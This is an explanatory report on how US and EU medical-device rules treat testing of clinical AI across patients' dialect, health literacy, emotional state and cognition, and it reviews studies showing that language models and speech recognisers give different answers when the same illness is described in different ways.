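# Do regulators require clinical AI to be tested across patients' dialect, literacy, emotional state and cognition?

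## What is a patient's communication style, and how do regulators test clinical AI?

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help diagnose, triage, treat or monitor patients. Much of it analyzes images or heart tracings, but some works with language, including symptom checkers that patients type into, chatbots that check on patients at home after surgery, and scribes that draft notes from consultations. These language-based tools depend on how patients describe their illness, and patients can describe the same illness very differently. In the United States and the European Union, many such products count as medical devices, so the maker has to show that the product works before selling it. It is less clear whether the maker must also show that it works for patients who speak a dialect, know few medical words, are frightened or are confused.

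A hypothetical 61-year-old woman is sweating and has felt pressure in the middle of her chest for forty minutes. She also has type 2 diabetes, which causes her no pain and is not why she is asking for help, but it raises the odds that the pressure comes from a heart attack. She might tell a triage system about it in any of these ways.

| Version | What she says | Where the diabetes went |
|---|---|---|
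| Plain standard English | "I've had pressure in the middle of my chest for forty minutes and I'm sweating. I have type 2 diabetes." | She names it |
| Dialect (Southern US) | "It's been bearing down on my chest going on forty minutes, and I've sweated clean through my shirt. I got sugar, too." | Into "sugar", a Southern word for the disease |
| Low health literacy | "My chest is heavy, since my show came on. I'm all wet. I take the white pill at breakfast, for my blood." | Into a pill she cannot name |
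| Minimising | "It's probably nothing, I ate too fast. Bit of tightness in my chest, forty minutes maybe, bit sweaty. My diabetes is fine." | She names it and waves it away |
| Confused | "It's pressing on me, here. It was this morning, or the news was on. I'm wet. The girl does my finger for the sugar. Is Frank home?" | Into a finger-prick test |

Communication style is how a patient expresses clinical facts, as distinct from the facts themselves. The table covers four of its traits. Dialect is a variety of a language shared by a region or group, including its accent. Speaking a second language is different but raises similar problems, and a patient can face both at once. In *Designing Beyond Language* (2025), an interview study with patient navigators (people who help patients through the health system), one navigator recalled trying to explain seizures to a child who called his condition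 "falling asleep". The child's language, from Guatemala, had another word for it. The navigator added that Spanish also varies among its speakers.

Health literacy is the ability to find, understand and use health information, including having the words to describe a symptom. It overlaps with ordinary literacy, but a fluent reader may still not know what a pill is for. Emotional register is the emotional tone of a patient's wording or voice, which may be anxious, flat, angry or minimising. Cognitive state is the patient's current ability to pay attention, remember and express themselves. Dementia, delirium, intoxication, aphasia (loss of language after brain injury) or intellectual disability can affect it.

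Style and fact are harder to separate than the definition suggests. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) describes a method in which a language model extracts the clinical facts from a patient's story before answering. The model is instructed to remove lay vocabulary, metaphors and words such as "scared", but also home remedies and any mention of having waited because of cost. A doctor would want some of that information, because herbal remedies can interact with drugs, delay changes the odds of a good outcome, and a sense of dread accompanies some heart attacks. Confusion makes the separation harder still, because it removes facts as well as rewording them. For example, the last row of the table omits the woman's forty minutes.

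*Patient Register Does Not Alter Clinical AI Diagnosis* (2026) defines communication style more narrowly. The researchers took 400 outpatient and emergency records from a Shanghai hospital and rewrote each in several registers, including highly anxious, dialect and high health literacy versions. They changed only the chief complaint and the history of the present illness, leaving the past history and physical examination unchanged. This isolates the effect of wording very well, but it also means that the woman's diabetes would probably be recorded in the past history, in clinical language, however she talked. A chatbot that has only her own words would not have that record.

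### Misreading the patient, and giving a reply the patient cannot use

Software can fail this woman in two ways. It can misread "sugar" as a remark about her diet and rate the call as routine. Or it can interpret her correctly but reply that her presentation is consistent with acute coronary syndrome and warrants emergent evaluation. That reply is medically correct, but it leaves her no safer, because she doesn't understand it and goes to lie down.

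The same trait can cause both failures. *DischargeBench* (2026), a test of chatbots that explain hospital discharge instructions, simulates patients with low or high health literacy. High-literacy patients describe symptoms precisely without coaching, while low-literacy patients misinterpret dosing intervals and hide their confusion by nodding. Asking low-literacy patients whether they understood is therefore a poor check. *The Biased Oracle* (2025), on how language models explain a diagnosis, treats understandability as a precondition of good communication, which means the information has to match the patient's education and cognitive capacity.

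The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights' *Language Access for Individuals with Limited English Proficiency* (2026) warns that language barriers may leave patients unable to explain symptoms or follow discharge instructions. It cites a 2023 survey by the health-policy organisation KFF of adults with limited English who had used health care in the previous three years. A third had trouble communicating with office staff, and 30% had trouble understanding a provider's instructions.

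The two failures need different tests. To look for misreading, a tester gives the software the same case in two wordings and compares the answers. This requires no patients. Researchers disagree about how often wording changes the answer, as the titles of the Shanghai study and *Same Illness, Different Voice* show. To find out whether a reply is usable, the tester needs someone to read it and act on it. Device regulators have a similar test called usability validation, in which representative users carry out critical tasks with the finished product.

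### Why style is harder to test than age or sex

A maker can usually compare performance by age or sex using the patient records it already holds. Many records also include race, though less consistently, but most lack information about communication style. *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* reports that clinicians rarely document health literacy in a structured field and instead mention it indirectly in remarks scattered through their notes. Nurses interviewed for *Changes in Nurse-Patient Communication Through Health Technologies* never used formal tools to measure it, and most did not know such tools existed. *Assessment Tools for Measuring Health Literacy and Digital Health Literacy* found four studies of hospitals that assess it routinely, two of them from the same hospital.

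Official statistics also capture dialect poorly. The Census Bureau sorts non-English languages into 42 groups, and the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights points out that "Chinese" covers both Mandarin and Cantonese, whose speakers cannot understand each other's speech. Mixteco, an indigenous language of Mexico, has more than 50 variants, many of them mutually unintelligible. The census question concerns languages other than English, so it does not record English dialects such as that of the Southern speaker in the table.

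Communication style also varies by degree, and scales measure it differently. *A Dataset and Resources for Identifying Patient Health Literacy Information* summarises a review of eleven screening instruments for health literacy, which found that the instruments measured different things and had from 16 to 64 questions. Two AI makers could therefore both report results for "low health literacy" but be referring to different groups of patients.

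A patient's communication style can also change. Delirium comes and goes over hours, fear rises with pain, and many people shift dialect depending on who is listening. The woman could give a plain account at noon and a confused one at midnight. A tester can assign her to one age band for the whole study but not to one style, so it is more natural to classify style by encounter than by person.

### How common low health literacy and limited English are

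The official US figures on health literacy come from a 2003 assessment. *The Health Literacy of America's Adults* (Kutner, Greenberg and colleagues, 2006) reported that 14% of adults had below basic health literacy, 22% basic and 53% intermediate. The CDC, the federal public health agency, still describes these as the only national data. Newer surveys measure related skills. On PIAAC, an international survey of adult skills, 28% of US adults have low literacy in English, according to USAFacts' *Which states have the highest and lowest adult literacy rates?*, and the Education Department's research arm, IES, put low numeracy at 34% in 2023, up from 29% in 2017. Patients need numeracy to follow instructions such as taking two tablets every eight hours. *Abbreviated versions of the shortened assessment of health literacy* reports that about 40% of adults in US emergency departments, where triage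 software would often be used, have inadequate, lower or marginal health literacy.

The figures for English proficiency are more recent. The federal government classifies people as having limited English proficiency if they, or someone in their household, report that they speak English less than "very well." In 2023 that was 27.6 million people, or 8.7% of the population over five. The 2025 census survey suggests little change. USAFacts' *How many people speak a language other than English at home* reports that 74.2 million people do so and that 63.1% of them speak English very well, which leaves about 27.4 million who do not. No comparable figure could exist for emotional register, since nearly everyone is frightened at some point in an emergency.

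### What makes software a medical device

Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. A device is an article intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, according to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) page *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device*. Intended use is the product's general purpose, and it includes the indications for use, which name the disease and the patient population. Intent is determined objectively, and the maker's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its distribution can all be evidence of it, according to *Step 1*, a page of FDA's online policy guide.

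Intended use also determines what the maker has to test. A triage tool for "adults with chest pain" covers all five versions of the woman, while one for "adults who read English fluently" covers fewer. A maker can therefore reduce the testing it has to do by naming a narrower population.

In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress excluded some software from the definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include administrative software, wellness software and electronic patient records. They also include certain decision-support tools that advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. That last exclusion does not cover tools that advise patients directly.

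For devices that need review before sale, the US has three main routes:

- A 510(k) notification, the usual route for moderate-risk devices, requires the maker to show that the product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already lawfully on the market, its predicate.
- A De Novo request is for a novel device of low or moderate risk that has no predicate. Once the FDA grants it, FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* explains, later makers can use that device as a predicate of their own.
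- Premarket approval, for the highest-risk class, is the most stringent. FDA's *Device Approvals and Clearances* describes it as resting on sufficient valid scientific evidence and not on a comparison with an older product.

If nobody tested the predicate on dialect speakers, for example, the equivalence comparison alone gives the next maker little reason to start. A De Novo decision is a better opportunity to require such testing, because the FDA can attach special controls to the new device type, and these bind every later maker of that type.

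The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most through 510(k) and most in radiology, cardiology and neurology. As of June 2026, the Congressional Research Service could find none that depended on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, and MedTech Dive reported the same in September. The closest product to one is a patient-facing application from RecovryAI. The FDA gave it breakthrough designation in March 2026, which speeds up review but does not permit sale.

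The EU has no central agency that approves devices. Under its Medical Device Regulation, the maker must show, through a conformity assessment, that the product meets the regulation's requirements for its "intended purpose", the EU term for intended use. For most products above the lowest risk class, a notified body (an independent organisation designated by a national authority) must examine the maker's evidence and quality system before the product can carry the CE mark and go on sale. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally falls above the lowest class.

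In both systems, the testing method most relevant to communication style is subgroup validation, which measures a device's performance separately in defined groups of patients as well as overall. Suppose a triage tool assesses 1,000 patients having heart attacks, of whom 900 describe their symptoms in standard English and 100 in dialect. It catches 873 heart attacks in the first group (97%) and 77 in the second (77%). Overall it catches 950 (95%), so a test that reported only the overall figure would not show that the tool misses nearly a quarter of heart attacks in dialect speakers.

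Generative models make testing harder. In August 2026, the FDA's device centre wrote that software evaluation has traditionally relied on a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but that the range for generative devices may be too large for this to be practical (quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). Variation in how patients phrase things accounts for much of that range.

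### Law, guidance, standards and discussion papers

Documents about device testing differ in how binding they are. Statutes and regulations are law, and a maker that breaks them can lose access to the market. Guidance explains how a regulator interprets the law. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) states that FDA guidance documents "do not legally bind the public or FDA." A maker may take another approach if it satisfies the law, but it then has to persuade a reviewer that it does, so guidance tends to have more influence in practice than its legal status implies.

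A technical standard is a specification published by a standards organisation, and following it is normally voluntary. In the EU, once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a maker that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Discussion papers have the least force of all. FDA's August 2026 discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and does not communicate the agency's expectations about evidence.

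Each rule gets one of four grades for each trait to reflect these differences. The table uses invented wording, with dialect as the example trait.

| Grade | What such a rule might look like |
|---|---|
| Names the trait in binding text | A regulation: "The manufacturer shall report accuracy separately for speakers of each major dialect." |
| Covers it only by a general duty | A regulation: "The device shall perform as intended in its intended population." |
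| Recommends it without binding force | Guidance: "Manufacturers should consider including speakers of different dialects in testing." |
| Silent | Nothing that reaches dialect, by name or by implication |

A single rule can receive different grades for different traits. A regulation can also name a trait without requiring a test for it. For example, it could mention literacy in connection with the instruction leaflet but set no requirement for the algorithm. The general duty grade is the most open to argument. A regulator could read "intended population" to include a woman who calls her diabetes "sugar", while a manufacturer could test on standard English alone and believe that it has complied.

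## Does AI that reads patients' words give different answers when the same illness is worded differently?

If the software gives the same answer however the patient talks, a maker loses nothing by testing it only on standard English. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues tested that assumption in *The Medium is the Message* (2025), and later papers have built on their method. They took 61 questions to cancer doctors, each attached to a patient summary written by GPT-4, and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. They altered each text in nine ways that left the symptoms unchanged. Two changes swapped or removed the patient's gender. Two made the tone more dramatic ("colorful") or more hesitant ("uncertain"). The other five changed only the typing, by adding exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or by using all lower case or all capitals.

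The researchers gave the messages to four models: GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2023), two sizes of Llama 3 (Meta, 2024), and Palmyra-Med, a smaller medical model. They recorded whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, to see a clinician, or to have a test or referral. Language models can answer the same text differently on different runs, so the researchers counted only changes beyond that variation. On average, rewording changed the advice about managing at home in an extra 7.3% of cases (plus or minus 2.4 points), and the dramatic tone changed it in an extra 12.9% (plus or minus 4.7). In cases where doctors had supplied a correct answer, the rate of wrongly telling patients to manage at home rose by 4.1 points on average and by 5.9 with the dramatic tone.

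Extra spaces changed the same advice in 6.4% of cases, fairly close to the 9.8% for the hesitant tone. Extra spaces carry no information about a patient's mood or background, so much of this effect is probably a general sensitivity to changes in the text rather than a reaction to how a certain kind of patient talks. Gourabathina and colleagues similarly claim that answers change, but not that a given style reliably pushes them in one direction. This sensitivity still matters to patients because typos and stray spaces are likely to be more common among people with limited English or little typing practice.

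In a second experiment, on 1,333 exam-style cases, the same models lost about 7 points of diagnostic accuracy under the gender and typing changes. The loss was similar whether the model read a written summary (7.5 points) or questioned a simulated patient over several turns (7.6). The researchers left out the two tones because clinicians had written the cases, so this experiment provides no evidence about the effect of emotion.

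### Whole retellings, and a comparison with physicians

Edits like these are small compared with the differences between real patients. *Same Illness, Different Voice*, from July 2026, retells the whole case instead. The researchers took 1,000 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing exam questions, and had a language model rewrite each one in three voices: a clinical voice, one that mentions the patient's worries about money and work throughout, and one that draws on family, tradition and bodily metaphor throughout. An automated check looked for every original fact in each retelling. Twelve open models, which anyone can download, then answered the questions. They had 3 to 24 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

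All twelve models did worse on both patient voices than on the clinical voice. Average accuracy was 63.5% in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the second and 53.1% in the third, a pooled loss of 9.6 points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 11.0). One patient with frontotemporal dementia says in the third voice, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," where the clinical version has "no hallucinations." Eight of eleven models picked the right diagnosis from the clinical version, but eight of eleven picked Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, from the patient's version.

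The patients' accounts differed from the clinical ones in more than voice. They were more than twice as long, and most contained some added detail that could matter medically, such as a home remedy. The generating model also ran at a more random setting when it wrote them. The researchers therefore do not attribute the accuracy gap to voice alone, although their checks make the simpler explanations less likely. The gap did not depend on the length of the account or the number of added details. In 84 questions, the generating model had pasted the full original exam text after the story about money and work, so the tested models had every fact in clinical language, but their accuracy was still 6.8 points lower than in the clinical voice (3.2 to 10.6).

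Telling the model to ignore how the patient talked removed only 14% of the gap. Having it first rewrite the account as clinical prose, as described earlier, halved the gap. But about a third of the rewrites of accounts in patients' voices gave an age that the patient had never stated, and that age was typically wrong by eight years.

Doctors' answers might also change with the wording. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared five models from 2024 and 2025 with ten physicians. They made 6,232 versions of 1,954 cases by changing the patient's gender or tone, and the physicians judged 2,454 of those versions. The tone edits were light and applied only to the 295 cases that contained a patient's own message. One only added "really" before "sometimes hurt when I sneeze". Three physicians judged each version, and no physician saw the same case twice. The physicians'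 majority view of the original case counted as the right answer.

Even a light edit can change a message's medical meaning, so the most useful comparison keeps only the cases where the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the edit. The last column of the table gives the average change in those cases, with gender and tone edits combined.

| Who answered | Accuracy on all original cases | Change after rewording (points) |
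|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

The physicians' figure partly reflects the method, because the filter drops cases where their majority answer changed. For the tone edits, it dropped between 9% and 27% of cases, depending on the question and the edit. Some of those changes occurred because different physicians read each version. The comparison therefore does not prove that physicians are unaffected by tone, but it establishes that models often changed their advice when physicians as a group did not. Accuracy on clean text poorly predicted which models would do this. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B were level on clean text but more than nine points apart after the edits.

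### Dialect, second languages and script

The most direct test of dialect, and the smallest, is *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026). Gabriel and Yusuf wrote 20 cases of possible COVID-19 in standard English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba-inflected English. Two models had to choose between COVID-19, another pneumonia and no disease. Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model from 2024, got 80% right in standard English, 65% in Pidgin and 60% in Yoruba-inflected English. N-ATLAS, a 2025 model built for Nigerian languages, scored 85%, 55% and 75% respectively.

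Llama's 15-point drop in Pidgin comes from three of the 20 cases, the only ones where its answer changed. All three answers went from right to wrong, but if dialect made no difference, three changes would still all go the same way one time in four. N-ATLAS changed its answer in ten of the 20 Pidgin cases, which is harder to attribute to chance. These results are a good reason to run a larger study, but 20 cases are too few to estimate how large the effect is.

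Speakers of one language may also write it in different scripts. Many people, for example, type Indian languages in Latin letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 3,153 WhatsApp messages from users of an Indian maternal-health organisation. About four in five of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Patients and caregivers wrote the messages for their own purposes, which makes them better evidence than text that a researcher has altered. Human annotators labelled each message as an emergency, a non-emergency or too vague to tell, and the study compared the models' labels with theirs.

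The researchers scored the models with weighted F1, a measure out of 100 that reflects both false alarms and misses. Averaged across languages, the five strongest models scored between 1 and 8 points lower on romanized messages than on messages in the native script. In Nepali, the gap reached 24 points for one model. People who type in Latin letters might also ask about different things, so the researchers also compared the scripts on identical content by translating 453 prompts from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, into both. The average gap on these prompts was 5.4 points, and the gap for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was about 3.

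Converting the romanized patient messages back into native script before triage raised GPT-4o's score from 75.9 to 80.1, slightly above the 78.5 it scored on messages that patients had written in native script. The model evidently already contained the knowledge needed to triage these messages, but the romanized spelling interfered with its use.

Differences between languages are harder to interpret. In *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model from May 2026, the same symptoms 30 times in each of six languages. The patient was 38 and had had a headache for two weeks, with worsening vision and morning nausea. The model's average severity rating was between 7.7 and 8.0 out of 10 in every language. How often it recommended the emergency room varied much more, and rose sharply when Wong added a sentence placing the patient in the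 United States.

| Language of the message | No location given | Patient in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| English | 30% | 40% |
| Arabic | 30% | 90% |
| Chinese | 20% | 97% |
| Spanish | 13% | 70% |
| Hindi | 0% | 73% |
| Japanese | 0% | 47% |

Wong concludes that the model infers the patient's country from the language and then applies that country's habits. In Japan, for example, patients usually start at a clinic. Two checks support this conclusion. Placing the English-speaking patient in Tokyo cut the emergency rate from 30% to 7%. Translating the Japanese message into English raised the rate from zero to 37%, so poor comprehension of Japanese is an unlikely cause.

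Whether the gap is an error depends on where the patient is. Advice to see a doctor may be right for someone writing Japanese in Osaka, and a human adviser would probably also infer the location from the language. That inference is wrong for a Hindi speaker in San Francisco. The model recommended the emergency room in none of 30 runs when it wasn't given the location and in 22 of 30 when it was. A maker selling only in the United States could easily avoid this mistake by stating the country in the model's instructions.

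Location does not fully explain the differences, though, because the rates across the six languages still ranged from 40% for English to 97% for Chinese when every patient was in the United States. No clinicians answered the same messages, so it is impossible to tell which rate is closest to correct. All 30 runs in each condition repeated a single case, so they measure how consistently the model treats this patient, not how often language would matter across a clinic's patients.

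None of these three studies includes a dialect of American English, so none covers the Southern woman who calls her diabetes "sugar." The Shanghai study described earlier did include dialect and concluded that register does not alter diagnosis, but its models also received part of each record in clinical language.

### Health literacy

A decision aid for choosing an antidepressant showed a very wide gap between simulated patients with limited and proficient health literacy. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) ran 500 conversations between the aid and the simulated patients, both of which used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. They built 60 medical profiles from US health records and had the simulator play each one in several styles. A patient with limited literacy might mention "my morning pill for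 my nerves", while a proficient one would name fluoxetine and the dose.

The aid interviews the patient and matches each thing the patient mentions to an entry in a fixed list of diagnoses, drugs and procedures. A search step finds the most likely entries, a language model picks one, and only that pick reaches the statistical model that recommends a drug. That pick was right 47.6% of the time for patients with limited literacy, 69.6% for those with a middle level and 81.9% for those with proficient literacy. The final recommendations also improved with literacy, from an F1 score (on a scale from 0 to 1) of 0.48 for limited literacy to 0.73 for proficient.

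This design is unusually sensitive to vocabulary because the aid keeps only the top-ranked candidate. Across all styles, the right entry was among the top twenty candidates 80% of the time but ranked first only 66% of the time. A system that kept several candidates, or asked the patient a follow-up question, would probably lose fewer correct entries.

Some of the simulated phrases also leave out the information needed to answer. Nobody could identify fluoxetine from "my morning pill for my nerves", or the diabetes drug from the chest-pain patient's "white pill at breakfast". A doctor would ask to see the bottle or look at the record. The 34-point gap therefore combines misreading with missing information. It also comes from one product talking to simulated patients, whom the researchers have yet to compare with real ones, so it does not establish how much worse language models in general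 perform for people with low health literacy. A maker of such a product would still want to know about the gap, which the overall figure of 66% does not show.

### Emotional register

*DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how 18 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, explained discharge instructions to simulated patients who were neutral, anxious or evasive. The cases came from 49 real hospital discharge notes, and another language model scored the results. Factual accuracy and completeness stayed much the same whatever the patient's emotional style, but scores for clarity and empathy varied, and anxious patients generally received the most supportive replies. The facts also held steady across literacy levels, but patients with low health literacy got less clear and less empathetic explanations. Of the two failures described earlier, these patients are more at risk of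 getting a reply they cannot use than a wrong one.

However, the dramatic tone had the largest effect of the nine changes tested in *The Medium is the Message*. The antidepressant aid's first choice was also correct less often for simulated patients who sounded depressed (62.0%) or anxious about their health (63.7%) than for calm patients with moderate literacy (69.6%).

The most likely explanation is that the software got its facts from different sources. In *DischargeSim* it had a structured version of the discharge record throughout the conversation, so a patient's anxiety could affect how it explained the facts but was unlikely to affect the facts themselves. A triage tool that has only the patient's message lacks that protection. But having a record does not always help. The cancer cases in *Sense and Sensitivity* included a record that the researchers left unchanged, yet Qwen2.5-32B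 lost 19.6 points on them when the patient's message became more dramatic, compared with 14.4 on Reddit posts with no record attached.

Most of these studies make the patient more emotional, but a patient who plays down symptoms may be in more danger. *Sense and Sensitivity* comes closest to testing this. It created a hesitant tone by adding words such as "maybe" and "a bit", which the woman with chest pressure also uses when she reports a "bit of tightness" for "forty minutes maybe". In cases where the physicians' advice didn't change, GPT-4o's accuracy on whether the patient should come in fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when the tone was hesitant. Anger has been studied less. Shawon and colleagues included combative patients, whose effect on the recommendations varied with their literacy.

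### Cognitive state

There is little evidence on cognitive state. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) comes closest, varying one at a time several effects that conditions such as dementia and delirium can have on a conversation, though it did not simulate the conditions themselves. Five leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, questioned simulated patients in 85 cases and then gave a diagnosis.

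Incoherent speech alone did not detectably reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 82.4% to 81.2%, a difference of one case out of 85, and three of the five models scored higher than they had with coherent patients. When patients invented or distorted symptoms, all five models' accuracy fell by 19 to 31 points. Accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 points when patients held back information and 10.3 points when they denied their condition.

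The incoherent patients talked at length and so revealed slightly more of the relevant facts than before, which Luo and colleagues acknowledge may explain why accuracy held up. The result may therefore not apply to someone with aphasia or advanced dementia, who may say very little. With 85 cases, the test could also have missed a real drop in accuracy of a few points.

Incoherence did appear to matter once some of the facts were wrong. Average accuracy fell from 56.5% when patients invented symptoms coherently to 40.9% when they did so incoherently. Invention and incoherence together are closer to real confusion than either alone, because people with some memory disorders fill gaps with events that never happened and believe what they are saying. But the scripts in *MedDialBench* were harsher than real confusion because they steered the model towards a plausible wrong diagnosis, which a confused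 patient's mistakes would not usually do. For instance, a patient with harmless vertigo reported the slurred speech of a stroke.

The antidepressant study included simulated distracted patients, but its results don't separate the effect of distraction from the effect of false information. Ten per cent of the medical statements these patients made had no basis in their profiles, compared with 0.4% for cooperative patients. Neither study simulates aphasia, intoxication or intellectual disability.

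### Do stronger models do better?

The null result on incoherent speech is the best sign that newer models cope better with awkward wording. *Script Gap* also suggests this, since the gap between scripts was widest in the smaller models. But the difference between the 2026 result and the 2025 result for GPT-4 shouldn't be read as progress, because the tests differed. In *MedDialBench* the models averaged between 9 and 18 turns of conversation, and a second question can make up for a badly worded first answer. The main experiment of *The Medium is the Message* gave the model only one message. Rerunning the nine edits on current models would be a much better test, but none of these papers does that. The newest model any of them tested is Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May 2026.

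Larger models do not reliably handle differences in patients' wording better. Among the twelve open models in *Same Illness, Different Voice*, the larger ones were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell at least as much on patient voices. Yao and colleagues compared six sizes of the Qwen model. The larger ones reacted less to anxious patients, but the gap in response quality between high-literacy and low-literacy patients tended to be wider (a correlation of 0.80 with model size, just short of statistical significance).

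Some of the effects also have little to do with comprehension, so better comprehension is unlikely to remove them. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model in *MedDialBench* with cooperative patients, at 90.6%, but its accuracy fell to 60.0% when patients invented symptoms. Wong found the language effect in a model that rated the symptoms as equally severe in every language. On this evidence, the effects of spelling, grammar and tone will probably keep shrinking, while errors caused by missing facts, false facts or assumptions about who the patient is seem more likely to persist.

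### Too much care or too little?

Rewording can move models towards recommending too little care or too much. In the main experiment of *The Medium is the Message*, rewording increased the share of patients for whom the models wrongly recommended staying at home, while overall accuracy hardly changed. Errors of the opposite kind must therefore have fallen by a similar amount, so the edits moved the models towards less care. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, most models recommended more unnecessary care than physicians did on the original cases, and rewording often made this worse. Both papers use similar edits and the same three questions about each patient, so the choice of models may explain much of the difference.

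The same kind of edit can lead models to recommend more care in one case and less in another. *Sense and Sensitivity* gives two examples of hesitant wording that did not change the physicians' advice. In the first, the edit made a patient with stomach pain after a spicy lunch sound less sure about the symptoms, and all five models switched to recommending a test or referral that the physicians thought unnecessary. In the second, a cancer patient reported a week of pain and difficulty when swallowing. The edit added "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect", and four of the five models stopped recommending a visit and tests, both of which the physicians wanted.

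Romanized messages produced a different kind of error, in which models more often applied the label "insufficient information". In *Script Gap*, four of the strongest models recognised almost the same share of emergencies in native script (66.8%) and in Latin letters (65.4%). But they gave that label to 19.4% of romanized emergencies, up from 11.9% in native script, and to 25.2% of romanized non-emergencies, up from 12.8%. The harm depends on how the service handles the label. A follow-up question would delay the patient by a few minutes, but an emergency sent to the back of a queue could wait for hours.

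## Does AI that listens to patients work equally well for every speaker?

The systems in the studies so far received the patient's words as text. Systems that listen to patients usually work in stages. A speech recogniser transcribes the sound by choosing the most probable words, and another step labels who said what. A language model then uses the transcript to write a clinical note or recommend care.

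A mistake at one stage becomes part of the input to the next. If the recogniser turns "I got sugar, too" into "I got shook up, too", the language model's ability to interpret "sugar" no longer helps. Mislabelling the speaker can be just as serious. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* gives the example of software passing on a clinician's question as the patient's statement, so "Any pain in your arm?" could end up in the note as arm pain.

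### Word error rate

Researchers usually measure speech recognition by its word error rate (WER). They compare the transcript with what the person actually said, count the wrong, missing and extra words, and divide by the number of words spoken:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ words spoken

Suppose the woman with chest pressure says, "The pressure in my chest has not gone away since it started forty minutes ago and I am sweating now." If the recogniser drops only "not" from these 20 words, the WER is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%, which would normally count as a good result. But the transcript now reads "The pressure in my chest has gone away". A transcript that dropped "the", "ago" and "and" would have a WER of 15% but preserve her meaning.

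Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond WER*, tested how a few extra transcription errors affect write-ups of consultations. They added background noise to recordings of 272 simulated consultations, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3 (an OpenAI recogniser from 2023) and had a language model write up each transcript. GPT-5.2 then judged the write-ups against a reference that physicians had checked. Light background noise raised the word error rate (WER) by only 0.71 points, from 16.5% to 17.3%, but the share of write-ups with an error that could plausibly put the patient at risk roughly doubled, from 13.6% to 27.2%. The study didn't vary the speaker, so it doesn't establish who is most at risk.

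However, most of the transcription errors examined in *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) did not change clinicians' understanding of the patient's condition. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances, some from real follow-up calls after cataract surgery, with faulty transcripts of them. WER poorly predicted which errors changed their understanding. A higher WER for one group of patients is therefore a good reason to investigate, but it does not measure harm.

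### Accents and dialects

Much of the recent work starts from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues. According to *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026), they tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft and found that the word error rate was roughly twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers. The gap was just as large when both groups said identical phrases, so vocabulary and grammar could not explain it.

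Speech recognisers have since become much better at standard American English, but the gap has not reliably closed. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings, comparing a standard accent in each set with the accent that had the highest error rate. The average gap in error rate ranged from 9 points, for Irish English against southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese-accented English against mainstream American. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

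These gaps are for the accent with the worst results, so they are larger than a typical accented speaker would experience. Most of the recordings were of people reading set texts, such as passages from *The Little Prince*, and none were of patients. The newest systems tested, from Google and Meta, came out in October and November 2025, so the results do not cover systems released this year.

Newer systems were sometimes far worse for particular speakers. On one set of recordings, a 2023 Meta system's word error rate was 65 points higher than an earlier OpenAI system's for people with an accent from Nkore, a Ugandan language. A maker that switches speech recognisers could therefore introduce a serious failure and not notice it if it tests only on standard English. The developers' own tests would often not reveal the failure either, because only 12 of the 61 evaluations that Metzger and colleagues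 counted in these systems' technical reports considered a range of accents.

Overall error rates can also hide which words go wrong. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) analysed 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. When speakers left out "is" or "are", as in "She happy", speech recognisers made more errors across the whole utterance. When speakers shortened a final consonant cluster, as in "tes'" for "test", the recognisers mainly got that one word wrong, and the overall error rate barely changed. "Chest" ends in the same cluster, so a recogniser could miss the most important word in a heart-attack call with little effect on its overall error rate. People shorten these clusters in other varieties of English too, including white working-class speech in the American South. Larger or better-trained versions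 of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

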